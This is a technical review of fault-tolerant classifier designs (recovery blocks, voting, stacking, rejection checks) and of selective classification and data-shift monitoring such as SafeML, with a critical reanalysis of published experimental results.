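Recovery blocks run the members one after another until one doesn't reject, and use that member's answer. If they all reject, so does the whole system. Software engineers have used this scheme for decades, with alternative versions of a program as the members. Because the system stops at the first answer, later members can't catch an error in it. The system takes as long as one member at best and as long as all of them combined at worst.

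In k-out-of-n voting, all n members process the input in parallel, and the adjudicator passes on a label if at least k of them agree on it and rejects otherwise. The design comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. Voting takes as long as the slowest member, provided the hardware can run them all at once, and it can't catch an error that k members share. With two classes and three members that always answer, at least two will agree, so a two-out-of-three vote never rejects. Rejections then have to come from the members' own checks or from a rule that all three must agree.

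Weighted voting takes about the same time but gives some members more influence. The weights can be fixed, based on each member's track record, or vary with its confidence in each prediction. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses both kinds of weight. However, one or two heavily weighted members can outvote the rest even when they are wrong.

Khokhar and colleagues set each member's weight to 1 − εw, where εw is its residual error. This barely distinguishes good members from bad ones, since members with residual errors of 1.6% and 10.4% get weights of 0.984 and 0.896. A common alternative, used as a baseline in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the member's accuracy. Taking 0.984 and 0.896 as the accuracies would give weights of 4.1 and 2.2.

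Stacking, a technique from machine learning, replaces the voting rule with another classifier, which learns from the members' labels and trust scores how to combine them. This top-level classifier can't start until every member has finished, so it adds its own running time to the total. The experiments used a random forest because faster classifiers gave poor results. The top-level classifier will miss an error if the members' outputs resemble those that accompanied correct answers in its training data.

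### One input, three designs

Suppose the network monitor receives traffic from a real attack. Three members classify it, each with an output check set at 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| Member | "Normal" | "Attack" | After the check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.26 | rejected | 1 ms |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | rejected | 5 ms |
| C | 0.07 | 0.93 | "attack" | 20 ms |

With A alone, the output check rejects the wrong label after 1 ms. Recovery blocks try A, B and C in order and return "attack" after 26 ms. Only one answer passes the checks, so two-out-of-three voting rejects the input after 20 ms. Without the checks, the three labels would be "normal", "attack" and "attack", and the vote would correctly return "attack".

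Now suppose C gives "normal" a probability of 0.93 instead. Recovery blocks deliver the wrong label because no other member checks C's answer. Voting still rejects the input. If B also gives "normal" a probability above 0.8, both designs deliver the wrong label.

### The order of recovery blocks

Khokhar and colleagues conclude that recovery blocks help only if the first members have low residual error and the later ones reject fewer inputs. The first members can reject many inputs, because a later member can make up for an early rejection but not for an early error. A member that rarely rejects shouldn't come first, because the others would then rarely run.

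They also recommend putting fast members first. If A answers 80% of all inputs and B answers half of the rest, the order A, B, C takes 4 ms on average. Any order that starts with C takes at least 20 ms.

The rule goes wrong if the last member never rejects. Take 1,000 inputs and two cautious members, followed by a third that always answers:

| Member | Inputs received | Right | Wrong | Passed on |
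|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 695 | 5 | 300 |
| Second | 300 | 170 | 10 | 120 |
| Third | 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first two members together make 15 errors and reject 120 inputs. The third labels all 120, getting 60 right and 60 wrong, which is worthwhile only if a rejection is more than half as bad as an error. The system may still be fairly accurate, but like an ordinary classifier it now labels every input, even those that every cautious member rejected, including the most unfamiliar ones. Khokhar and colleagues' system for tabular data rejected no unknown inputs when it ended with a plain decision tree, and between 48% and 98% of them without the tree, depending on the data set.

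### When a rejection is a clue

In the same tests, only stacking gave more right answers than the main classifier on two-class data. It did so by using the members' rejections as evidence. Suppose the members reject 100 inputs in the top-level classifier's training data, and 90 of those are attacks. The top-level classifier can learn to answer "attack" for that pattern of rejections, which turns 100 rejections into 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

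This works if the training data cover normal operation much better than they cover all possible attacks, so that an unfamiliar input is probably an attack. It doesn't carry over to problems with many classes, such as nine kinds of flower, where a rejection may show that a photograph is unusual but not which flower is in it. Even with two classes, the learned rule can fail. If a new sensor makes normal data look unfamiliar, the members will reject it and the top-level classifier will report an attack every time.

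### Why members must fail on different inputs

A system might have three members that never reject and are each wrong on 10% of inputs in a two-class task. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of inputs, and all three on 0.1%. Requiring all three to agree would cut the residual error to 0.1% but would also reject 27% of inputs. If all three fail on exactly the same inputs, the residual error stays at 10% and the system never rejects.

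Khokhar and colleagues use three measures to choose members:

- Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two members give different outputs, with rejection counted as an extra label.
- Double fault is the share that both members get wrong.
- Double reject is the share that both members reject.

Suppose two members process 100 inputs:

| Member A | Member B | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80 |
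| wrong | right | 4 |
| right | wrong | 2 |
| rejected | right | 5 |
| wrong | rejected | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 4 |
| rejected | rejected | 3 |

Disagreement is 0.13, double fault 0.04 and double reject 0.03. A is wrong on 10% of inputs and B on 6%, so double fault would be only 0.006 if their errors were independent.

Double fault matters most of the three for safety, because comparing the two members cannot reveal an error they share. With three or more members, it counts only inputs that all of them get wrong, so it misses cases where two wrong members outvote a right one. Double reject shows how often a second member fails to help after the first has rejected. High disagreement is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that one member is bad. The highest disagreement in the experiments involved the two weakest classifiers.

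The published disagreement figures also don't fit the definition. One tabular member rejects 13.8% of inputs and another rejects none, so their outputs must differ on at least 13.8% of them, yet the reported disagreement is 5%. The figures fit a different measure, the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two members is right, which would be 0.11 in the example.

### How independent are the errors?

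The main objection to redundancy, that redundant programs tend to fail on the same inputs, predates its use with classifiers. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defense program, each written by a different programmer working alone. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

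Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Another reason classifiers fail together is that they usually learn from the same examples. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested pairs of networks on handwritten digits and accepted a label only if both gave it.

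| Pair | Errors of each network | Same wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar convolutional networks | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| One convolutional, one fully connected | 0.42% and 1.60% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

If the first pair's errors were independent, their shared error rate would be at most 0.002%, so an engineer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. Pairing two different architectures barely reduced the shared errors but more than tripled the rejections.

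*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Applied to undetected errors, it is 54% for the first pair, whose error rate fell from an average of 0.455% to 0.21%.

The image classifiers that Khokhar and colleagues tested did worse in this respect. Two different networks with output checks had residual errors of 5.1% and 6.5%, and both were wrong on the same inputs about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this overlap would be about 0.3%. These figures are averages over three data sets, but even if all the errors fell in one of them, independent errors would overlap on only 1% of inputs. The effectiveness is therefore about a third. In their tabular voting system, two of the five members even use the same kind of decision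 tree as the main classifier.

The inputs are part of the cause. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier five times each to identify land cover in an aerial image. All ten were wrong in all five runs on 1,156 pixels, about 3% of the test set. In one run, 83% of the wrong labels on pixels that all ten got wrong came from mistaking one particular class for another. No voting rule could have given the right label for those pixels.

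The training objective may also matter. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared ImageNet networks using a score that is 0 if two networks' errors overlap only by chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. Scores were generally very high, up to 0.793. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that ordinary classifiers made similar errors to each other on images with conflicting cues, while classifiers built from image generators had a different pattern of errors. Combining the two kinds might therefore give an ensemble more diverse members.

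Adding more members of the same kind helps very little. By a standard formula, which Bugaud uses, n members with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Among 17 models that answer questions about images, ρ averaged 0.67 within families of related models. At that level, five members are equivalent to 1.36 independent ones, and adding more never raises the figure above 1.5. On 2.5% of questions in one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family one vote recovered about a quarter of those cases but lost slightly more accuracy on other questions than it gained.

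Using more accurate members doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models did so more often. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% agreement, but that baseline is too low if one wrong answer is more plausible than the others.

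Correlated errors do less damage to a system that can reject than to one that must answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A rule that answered only when all 15 agreed would therefore be wrong on at most 1.6% of all questions, though it would also reject many that the best model gets right.

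Developers can make errors more independent by giving members different information. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), classifiers trained on separate examples and separate features had error correlations of around 0.01, on a scale where identical classifiers with 60% accuracy would score 0.24. But each member then has less to learn from. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a system with 15 members and three kinds of features. Members that used the same kind of features disagreed on only 17% of inputs. Mixing the kinds made the errors somewhat more diverse, but members using two of the three kinds were weaker, so the combined system was only modestly better than its best member.

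## How well did the combined designs do in tests?

The group in Florence and Trondheim has published two rounds of experiments on its designs. In 2024, Zoppi and colleagues tested input checks, output checks and wrappers that combine the two. In 2025, Khokhar and colleagues ran similar tests with more classifiers and added recovery blocks, both kinds of voting, and stacking. Neither round tested watchdog timers or self-checking classifiers, so seven of the nine designs have results.

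### The 2025 test data

Three of the data sets are tabular, with hundreds of thousands of rows each. In all three, the task is to tell normal operation from an anomaly. The unknown inputs are the kinds of anomaly that the researchers left out of training.

| Data set | Contents | Held out of training | Unknown share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | Network traffic with six classes of attack | Two brute-force attacks (on SSH and FTP logins) and infiltration | 20% |
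| MetroPT | A metro control system with air and oil leaks | Oil leaks | 12% |
| ARANCINO | A software system with nine kinds of error | Errors in three services | 8% |

The main classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, all with default settings. The input checks were two other classifiers, Extra Trees (an ensemble of randomized decision trees) and linear discriminant analysis (which separates classes with a straight boundary). The output check rejected any prediction with a top probability below 0.8.

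The three image data sets contain flowers, faces (FER2013) and food, shrunk to at most 96 by 96 pixels. To make the unknown images, the researchers rotated test pictures by 90 degrees, shifted their colors, added noise, or used an image generator. They made a second batch with the fast gradient sign method, which slightly changes every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

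### A random forest on three data sets

The table shows the results of each check for the random forest. The input check is Extra Trees, and the wrapper combines it with the output check. The last column gives the share of rejections that would have been errors.

| Data set (error rate alone) | Check | Residual error | Rejected | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroPT (0.126) | Output | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.065 |
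| | Input | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.996 |
| | Wrapper | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.992 |
| CICIDS18 (0.123) | Output | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.297 |
| | Input | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.441 |
| | Wrapper | 0.025 | 0.223 | 0.439 |
| ARANCINO (0.062) | Output | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.212 |
| | Input | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.661 |
| | Wrapper | 0.014 | 0.092 | 0.523 |

On MetroPT, the forest's error rate is almost the same as the share of oil leaks in the test set. The input check rejected all the leaks, and nearly everything it rejected was an error. So the forest must have labeled almost every leak "normal" and made hardly any other mistakes. Its confidence on the leaks was also high, since the output check found almost no predictions with confidence below 0.8. This is the ideal case for an input check because the unfamiliar inputs are nearly the same ones the forest got wrong.

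On CICIDS18, the input check rejected many correct answers. It rejected 83% of the held-out attacks, and these rejections amounted to 16.6% of the whole test set. The errors it caught came to only 9.8%, so the forest must have correctly flagged at least 6.8% of the test set as anomalous without ever having seen those kinds of attack. These discarded answers make up more than half of the check's needless rejections. Still, 44% of all its rejections caught errors, well above the 12% that random rejection would give.

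An input check doesn't use the main classifier's answer, so it rejects the same inputs whichever classifier it protects. It therefore prevents few errors when the classifier's mistakes are mostly on inputs it accepts. With naive Bayes as the main classifier on CICIDS18, the same check again rejected 22.2% of inputs, but the error rate only fell from 26.9% to 25.3%. Only 7% of the rejected inputs would have been misclassified, compared with 27% if inputs had been rejected at random. Naive Bayes labeled nearly all of the rejected attacks correctly.

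### Rejection rates on unknown inputs

Khokhar and colleagues also measured how often each design rejected inputs when the test set contained only unknown ones. The single-classifier designs here use the random forest for tabular data and DenseNet, an image network, for pictures.

| Design | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
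| Output check | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Wrapper | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Recovery blocks | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Voting | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Weighted voting | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Stacking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

(The recovery blocks are the version without a last member that almost always answers. The tabular wrapper uses linear discriminant analysis as its input check, which is why it can reject less than the Extra Trees check in the first row.)

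The output check and stacking both have rejection rates of zero on MetroPT, but for opposite reasons. The forest with an output check classifies an oil leak as "normal" with high confidence, so the check doesn't reject the error. The stacked system also gives an answer, but it uses its members' rejections as evidence of an anomaly. Its accuracy on MetroPT was close to perfect, so it must have labeled nearly all the leaks correctly. Rejection rates alone can't distinguish these two cases, and Khokhar and colleagues are too hard on stacking when they treat its zeros on all three tabular data sets as a sign of unhandled errors.

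The tabular recovery blocks reject an input only if both input checks flag it, which happened for just 48% of the unknown inputs on ARANCINO. On all three tabular data sets, voting rejected the same share of unknown inputs as the single input check, to two decimals. It is hard to tell why, because Khokhar and colleagues don't state how many of the five members had to agree.

Rejecting most unknown inputs means little if the check also rejects many familiar ones. The share of familiar inputs that the Extra Trees check rejected follows from the published totals. On CICIDS18, the check rejected 22.2% of all inputs. Unknown inputs made up 16.6 percentage points of that, and familiar inputs made up the other 5.6, which is about 7% of all familiar inputs. The same calculation gives about 1% on MetroPT and practically zero on ARANCINO.

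### What had the input checks seen?

These last figures are suspiciously good. On ARANCINO, the check rejected 82% of the held-out errors and almost no familiar inputs, even though the familiar inputs included other errors in the same system. On MetroPT, it rejected every oil leak and passed nearly all the air leaks and normal readings.

Zoppi and colleagues describe the input check as a binary classifier that decides whether an input belongs to the training distribution or is unknown. Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis both learn from labeled examples, so each would have needed examples of unknown inputs as well as familiar ones. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper explains where the unknown examples came from. For tabular data, the only unknown inputs either paper describes are the held-out classes. Both papers reject creating unknown inputs by adding random noise to ordinary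 rows, because the result may still look familiar or may belong to a different class.

The most likely explanation is that the checks were trained on examples of the held-out classes, presumably different rows from those in the test set. The random forest's training data would then have contained no oil leaks, for example, while its check's training data would have included some. This is an inference, and the training examples might have come from another source. If it is right, the rates of 0.82 to 1.00 show how well a classifier recognizes a kind of anomaly it was trained on, and give little idea of how it would respond to a new one.

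It would also make the comparison with the unprotected forest unfair. Anyone who has examples of oil leaks can add them to the forest's training data with the label "anomalous", and the forest might then classify most of them correctly without any rejections. A fair test would keep one kind of anomaly out of the training data for both the main classifier and the check.

Even if the checks were clean, the results would also be limited by having only one choice of held-out classes per data set. The percentages are fairly precise because there are so many rows, but whether a check catches the next unknown failure depends on what that failure is, and MetroPT has only one example.

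### The 0.8 threshold

The output check looks useless on tabular data, in large part because of its threshold. Khokhar and colleagues write that they chose 0.8 after looking at the experimental results and the classifiers' probabilities, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. Choosing a threshold this way normally makes a method look better than it is, but here they used one value for every classifier, and it suited few of them. On CICIDS18, the forest rejected 0.1% of inputs and logistic regression rejected 62%.

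The next table shows how the random forest did in 2024 with the threshold that Zoppi and colleagues adjusted to it:

| Data set | No check | Threshold 0.8 | Adjusted threshold | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 12.3% wrong | 12.3% wrong, 0.1% rejected | 3.9% wrong, 9.7% rejected | 87% |
| MetroPT | 12.6% wrong | 12.6% wrong, 0.05% rejected | 11.4% wrong, 3.8% rejected | 30% |
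| ARANCINO | 6.3% wrong | 5.6% wrong, 2.6% rejected | 4.6% wrong, 10.1% rejected | 17% |

On CICIDS18, moving the threshold removed more than two thirds of the errors, and 87% of the rejections were warranted. The best input check there left fewer errors (2.4%), but it rejected 23.1% of inputs, and only 43% of those rejections were warranted. By the earlier rule for weighing rejections against errors, the input check is better only if a rejection is less than about a ninth as bad as an error. Most of the forest's errors could already be detected from its probabilities, which were above 0.8 for those errors but higher still for nearly all of its correct answers.

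The 2025 experiments dropped the adjusted threshold, which makes it seem that only an input check can protect a random forest on this data. The MetroPT results support that view, since no threshold tried there helped much. On CICIDS18, the gain from the adjusted threshold does not extend to all tree ensembles. With XGBoost, it left 7.6% wrong while rejecting 15.2%. A risk-coverage curve for each classifier would have shown all of this without requiring anyone to choose a threshold.

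Khokhar and colleagues chose the members of their combined systems in a similar way, using error and diversity scores averaged over the same experiments. They could have made both choices using each data set's validation portion, which held 20% of the rows. The combined systems' results are therefore probably somewhat optimistic. I would put less weight on the ranking among them than on the large contrasts between input and output checks.

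### Pictures, and two numbers that conflict

On images, the output check prevented more errors than the input check. Averaged over the three data sets, DenseNet with only an input check classified 78.7% of images correctly and 18.1% wrongly, and rejected 3.2%. With only an output check, it classified 62.2% correctly and 5.1% wrongly, and rejected 32.7%. The output check alone therefore gave 13 points fewer errors but also 16.5 points fewer right answers, so it is preferable if a rejection is less than 0.44 times as bad as an error.

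The 3.2% overall rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the table of unknown inputs, where the same check rejects 99%, 83% and 86% of the altered images. Khokhar and colleagues state that unknown images make up 20% of each test set, so rejecting an average of 89% of them would alone mean rejecting about 18% of all images. Both rates can be right only if unknown images make up at most 3.6% of the test sets. Elsewhere, the researchers say they altered 40% of the test images, which would widen the gap.

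The two numbers can't both be right for the same check on the same data, and other results don't show which is wrong. Adding an input check to the output check of InceptionV3, another of the networks, raised rejections only from 27.9% to 29.7%. This fits the low figure, although that check used a different network. But in the table of unknown inputs, adding an input check to DenseNet's output check raised rejections of altered flowers from 32% to 87%, which fits the high figure. Perhaps the tables come from different runs or different test sets. Until the conflict is resolved, the experiments don't show whether input checks work on images.

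The 2024 image tests used other data sets and show how a large drop in residual error can mislead. AlexNet mislabeled 40.8% of the pictures in STL-10, a set with ten classes. A wrapper cut this to 13.9% of all pictures, but it rejected more than half of the pictures and labeled only 33.7% correctly, so 29% of the answers it gave were wrong. An output check with an adjusted threshold roughly halved the errors and kept accuracy at 50.8%.

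All the main image classifiers in both rounds are designs from 2012 to 2016, chosen because they were widely used. They make many errors on these small pictures, so there are plenty for a check to catch. A stronger network would make fewer errors, and those that remained might be harder to detect. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (2026), a more recent comparison of image models, gives one reason to expect trouble with a fixed cutoff. It reports that confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on "consensus" images, but that models were systematically overconfident on "controversial" ones, especially at confidences between 0.8 and 1.0, which a threshold of 0.8 accepts.

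### Federated learning

*Orchestrating Fail-Safe, Black-Box Models Within Federated Learning Scenarios* (KhoKhar, Zoppi and Shah, 2025) applies the approach to federated learning, in which several organizations build a shared model without pooling their data. Normally, each participant trains a copy of the same network and sends its weights to a server, which combines them. In this version, participants can train any kind of model and share only a runnable copy whose internals stay hidden. An adjudicator then combines the copies' outputs.

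The group reports substantially fewer misclassifications than with ordinary federated learning. But the new system combines several different models instead of using a single averaged network, and it can also reject inputs. Even random rejection lowers the number of misclassifications, so the size of the benefit depends on how many inputs each system answers. Comparing the systems when both answer the same share of inputs, or giving the ordinary system its own output check, would separate the effect of combining models from the effect of rejection.

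### Tests by other groups

Independent researchers have mostly compared the scores used in such checks, and seldom whole designs. Their methods have features that the Florence experiments lack. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared detectors of unfamiliar images by AURC and AUGRC, which cover every threshold, so no result depends on choosing a single one such as 0.8. They sorted the unfamiliar data sets by how far they lie from the familiar ones, and corrected their statistical tests for the number of comparisons. They also tested the detectors on both convolutional networks trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer.

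The choice of unknown inputs matters as much as the scoring. *In or Out?* (2023) addressed problems in how researchers test detectors of unfamiliar inputs on ImageNet. It introduced NINCO, a new collection of unfamiliar images, and simple "unit tests", and used both to evaluate many detectors on many architectures. Some weaknesses were specific to particular models, and pretraining affected how well detection worked. Similar unit tests for the nine designs could include kinds of input that neither the main classifier nor its checks were trained on, which would answer the question that the oil leaks leave open.

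## Does rejection still work when the data change?

The guarantees for rejection thresholds, including those of conformal prediction, assume that future inputs come from the same source as the examples used to set the threshold. If the source changes, the threshold stays the same, but the scores and the error rate may both change.

If a shift in the data raises the error rate of the main classifier in the four-way count from 10% to 30%, whether rejection still works depends on the scores.

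| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 8,600 | 200 | 1,200 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Shifted, checks work as before | 6,689 | 600 | 2,711 | 73% | 8.2% |
| Shifted, scores stay high | 6,700 | 2,700 | 600 | 94% | 29% |
| Shifted, scores fall | 2,100 | 60 | 7,840 | 22% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the checks still catch 80% of the errors and reject few correct answers, but the selective risk more than triples because three times as many errors reach the checks. In the third row, wrong answers score about as high as correct ones, so the checks do little better than random rejection. In the last row, the answers are nearly as reliable as before, but the system answers only about one input in five.

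*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows all of these problems in experiments on CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of a rejection rule chosen for the old mixture fell to 75.3%. Resetting the rule for the exact new mixture brought precision back to 93.5%, but coverage dropped to 45.5%.

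A change in the correct labels was harder to handle, because no check on the inputs can detect it if the inputs look the same. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating the rule on freshly labeled examples restored precision to 91.3% but cut coverage by about half. At 10%, the recalibrated rule rejected everything.

Evidence about scores that stay high comes from networks that classify satellite images. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the 2020 one with the same main title, measured how much accuracy improved when each network rejected its least confident 10% of predictions. The gain shrank to zero as the shift grew more severe. For the most overconfident networks it became negative, so the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

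Confidence can also fail to drop when a model has less evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model's confidence changed only modestly after two thirds of the video frames were removed. The seriousness of this depends on how many answers became wrong, since some questions can be answered from a few frames.

### Scores that keep their order

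When the data shift, someone who notices and has labels can reset the threshold. That doesn't fix a score that no longer ranks risky inputs below safe ones. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, looked for scores that avoid this problem. They wanted a single score to catch three kinds of error: mistakes on familiar data, mistakes on known classes whose appearance has changed, and labels given to inputs from new classes.

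One proposal ranks predictions by the margin between the two largest raw scores before softmax, f₁ − f₂. One version uses the raw scores directly, and another first divides each class's score by the length of its weight vector in the last layer, which turns the score into a distance from that class's boundary. Temperature scaling can't change the ranking by margin, though it can change the ranking by largest class probability.

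With many classes, ranking inputs by largest class probability can differ a lot from ranking them by margin. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and on one input the top class's logit leads the second by 6 and the other 998 by 7. Each of those 998 classes is very unlikely, but together they reduce the top probability to 0.52. On another input, the top class leads the second by only 1 and all the others by 15, which gives a top probability of 0.73. The second input therefore ranks higher by largest class probability, even though the first has a much clearer winner and ranks higher by margin.

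The next table shows results for EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. The first number in each cell is the average selective risk over coverages up to 10%, and the second is the average over all coverages, both in percent.

| Score | ImageNet only | With corrupted images | With new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-score margin | 0.2 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 4.8 | 1.0 / 11.7 |
| Largest class probability | 3.2 / 3.4 | 4.5 / 5.9 | 13.1 / 12.6 |
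| Nearest-neighbor distance | 1.0 / 4.6 | 1.2 / 6.8 | 1.2 / 10.8 |
| Energy | 8.1 / 6.9 | 12.8 / 11.1 | 27.3 / 18.1 |

In the last column, about a quarter of the images belong to new classes. A strict threshold on the largest class probability didn't help there, since the most confident predictions were no more likely to be right than the rest. With the margin, the most confident predictions were about 99% right. The margin also did best when Liang and colleagues tested a mixture of all three kinds of image. But they used 19 kinds of corruption on 50,000 images each, so new classes made up less than 2% of that mixture, and we can learn little from the result about new classes.

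The margin's advantage over the largest class probability didn't extend to the two data sets taken from WILDS. On shifted photographs from wildlife cameras, the average risk was 10.0% with the margin and 10.1% with the largest class probability. On shifted Amazon reviews, it was 14.2% with the margin and 14.0% with the largest class probability. The reviews have only five classes, so few unlikely classes can distort the largest class probability. That can't explain the photograph result, because the photographs have well over a hundred classes.

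### The likelihood-ratio rule

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, started from the question of what the best possible score would be. They treated rejection as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of the inputs it gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, then gives the rule:

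answer if p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ, otherwise reject

The proof compares this rule with any other that answers the same share of the right predictions.

1. The two rules disagree on two groups of inputs. Call G the inputs that only the ratio rule answers, and H those that only the other rule answers.
2. Both rules answer the same share of the right predictions, so G and H must each contain an equal share of them, s.
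3. Everywhere in G, p_w is at most p_c / γ, so G contains at most s / γ of the wrong predictions. Everywhere in H, p_w is larger than p_c / γ, so H contains at least s / γ of them.
4. The ratio rule therefore lets through no more wrong predictions than the other rule.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an answer is right is αr / (αr + ε), where r is the ratio and α and ε are the classifier's accuracy and error rate. This chance grows with r, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by their chance of an error, as Chow's rule does. But even with a good ranking, a fixed threshold on r can become too lenient when the data change, because the chance also depends on the classifier's accuracy. At r = 3, an answer is right 96.4% of the time if the accuracy is 90%, but only 87.5% of the time if a shift lowers it to 70%.

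Heng and Soh estimate the ratio in a new way. Instead of a single nearest-neighbor distance, they measure two, u to the nearest training examples that the classifier got right and v to the nearest ones it got wrong. Their score is log(v / u). If u is 2 and v is 6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score approximates the ratio because examples lie closer together where their density is high. They change the Mahalanobis distance in the same way, using separate averages and covariances for right and wrong predictions.

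They tested these scores on ImageNet mixed with several shifted versions, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs of objects in unusual positions. The table shows average selective risk over all coverages, in percent. CLIP matches images to descriptions of the classes. This EVA network is less accurate than the one above.

| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets | Amazon reviews, shifted |
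|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Raw-score margin | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 9.8 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Distances to right and wrong examples | 5.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| The same, combined with the margin | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

Using misclassified examples cut the risk of the nearest-neighbor score by 40% for CLIP and by a third on the reviews. But the margin alone did slightly better than this new score in all three columns, and combining the two reduced risk only a little further. The combination is useful mainly when labeled data are already available. On plain ImageNet, CLIP's risk was 4.8% with the margin alone, 4.6% when the combination used 1% of the labeled examples, and 4.0% when it used all of them.

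Heng and Soh also prove, under special assumptions, that a weighted sum of two optimal scores is optimal. The sum helps because each score makes mistakes that the other doesn't. The proof doesn't explain this benefit, since two scores that were both optimal for the same data would rank all inputs identically, and adding them would change nothing. Optimality also requires p_c and p_w to describe the data in use, but both are estimated from familiar examples.

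Both papers judge scores by whole risk-coverage curves on the shifted data. These curves measure how well the scores still rank predictions, and the shift term in Rabanser and Papernot's list concerns damage to this ranking. The curves don't measure whether a threshold chosen beforehand still meets its target, a question Liang and colleagues leave to future work.

### Monitoring whole batches

Some shifts can be detected only by looking at many inputs together. Suppose a sensor's readings normally average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5, and a fault adds 3 degrees to each. A single reading of 23 is ordinary, so an input check accepts it. But the average of 100 independent readings normally has a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees, so an average of 23 is a strong sign that something has changed.

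SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, monitors classifiers this way:

1. During training, it stores the distribution of each feature for each class.
2. In use, it collects inputs in a buffer and groups them by the label the classifier gave them.
3. It measures the distance between the stored distributions and those in the buffer.
4. If the distance is small, the system keeps trusting the classifier. If it is large, the system switches to another method or calls a human, as when a car asks the driver to take over. In between, it can collect more data.

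One of its distances, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each point. For the faulty sensor, the true gap is 0.24 and occurs at 21.5 degrees. With 100 readings, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.13 only 5% of the time, so the fault will usually be detected. With 20 readings, that limit rises to about 0.29, so the fault will often be missed.

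The original method left the buffer size and the alarm threshold to the user. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, calculate the buffer size from the difference the monitor should detect and the desired chance of detecting it. They set the threshold by measuring how far misclassified test examples lie from the training data. In tests on German traffic signs and in a driving simulator, they found that misclassified inputs lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones.

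Their starting threshold seems too lenient, though, because it comes from a batch containing only misclassified inputs. If 30% of a real batch consists of such inputs and the rest look familiar, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only about 30% as large, which is too small to trigger the alarm. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes tuning the threshold as a challenge. Others have used the method anyway, and *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications from robotics to drones that inspect wind turbine blades.

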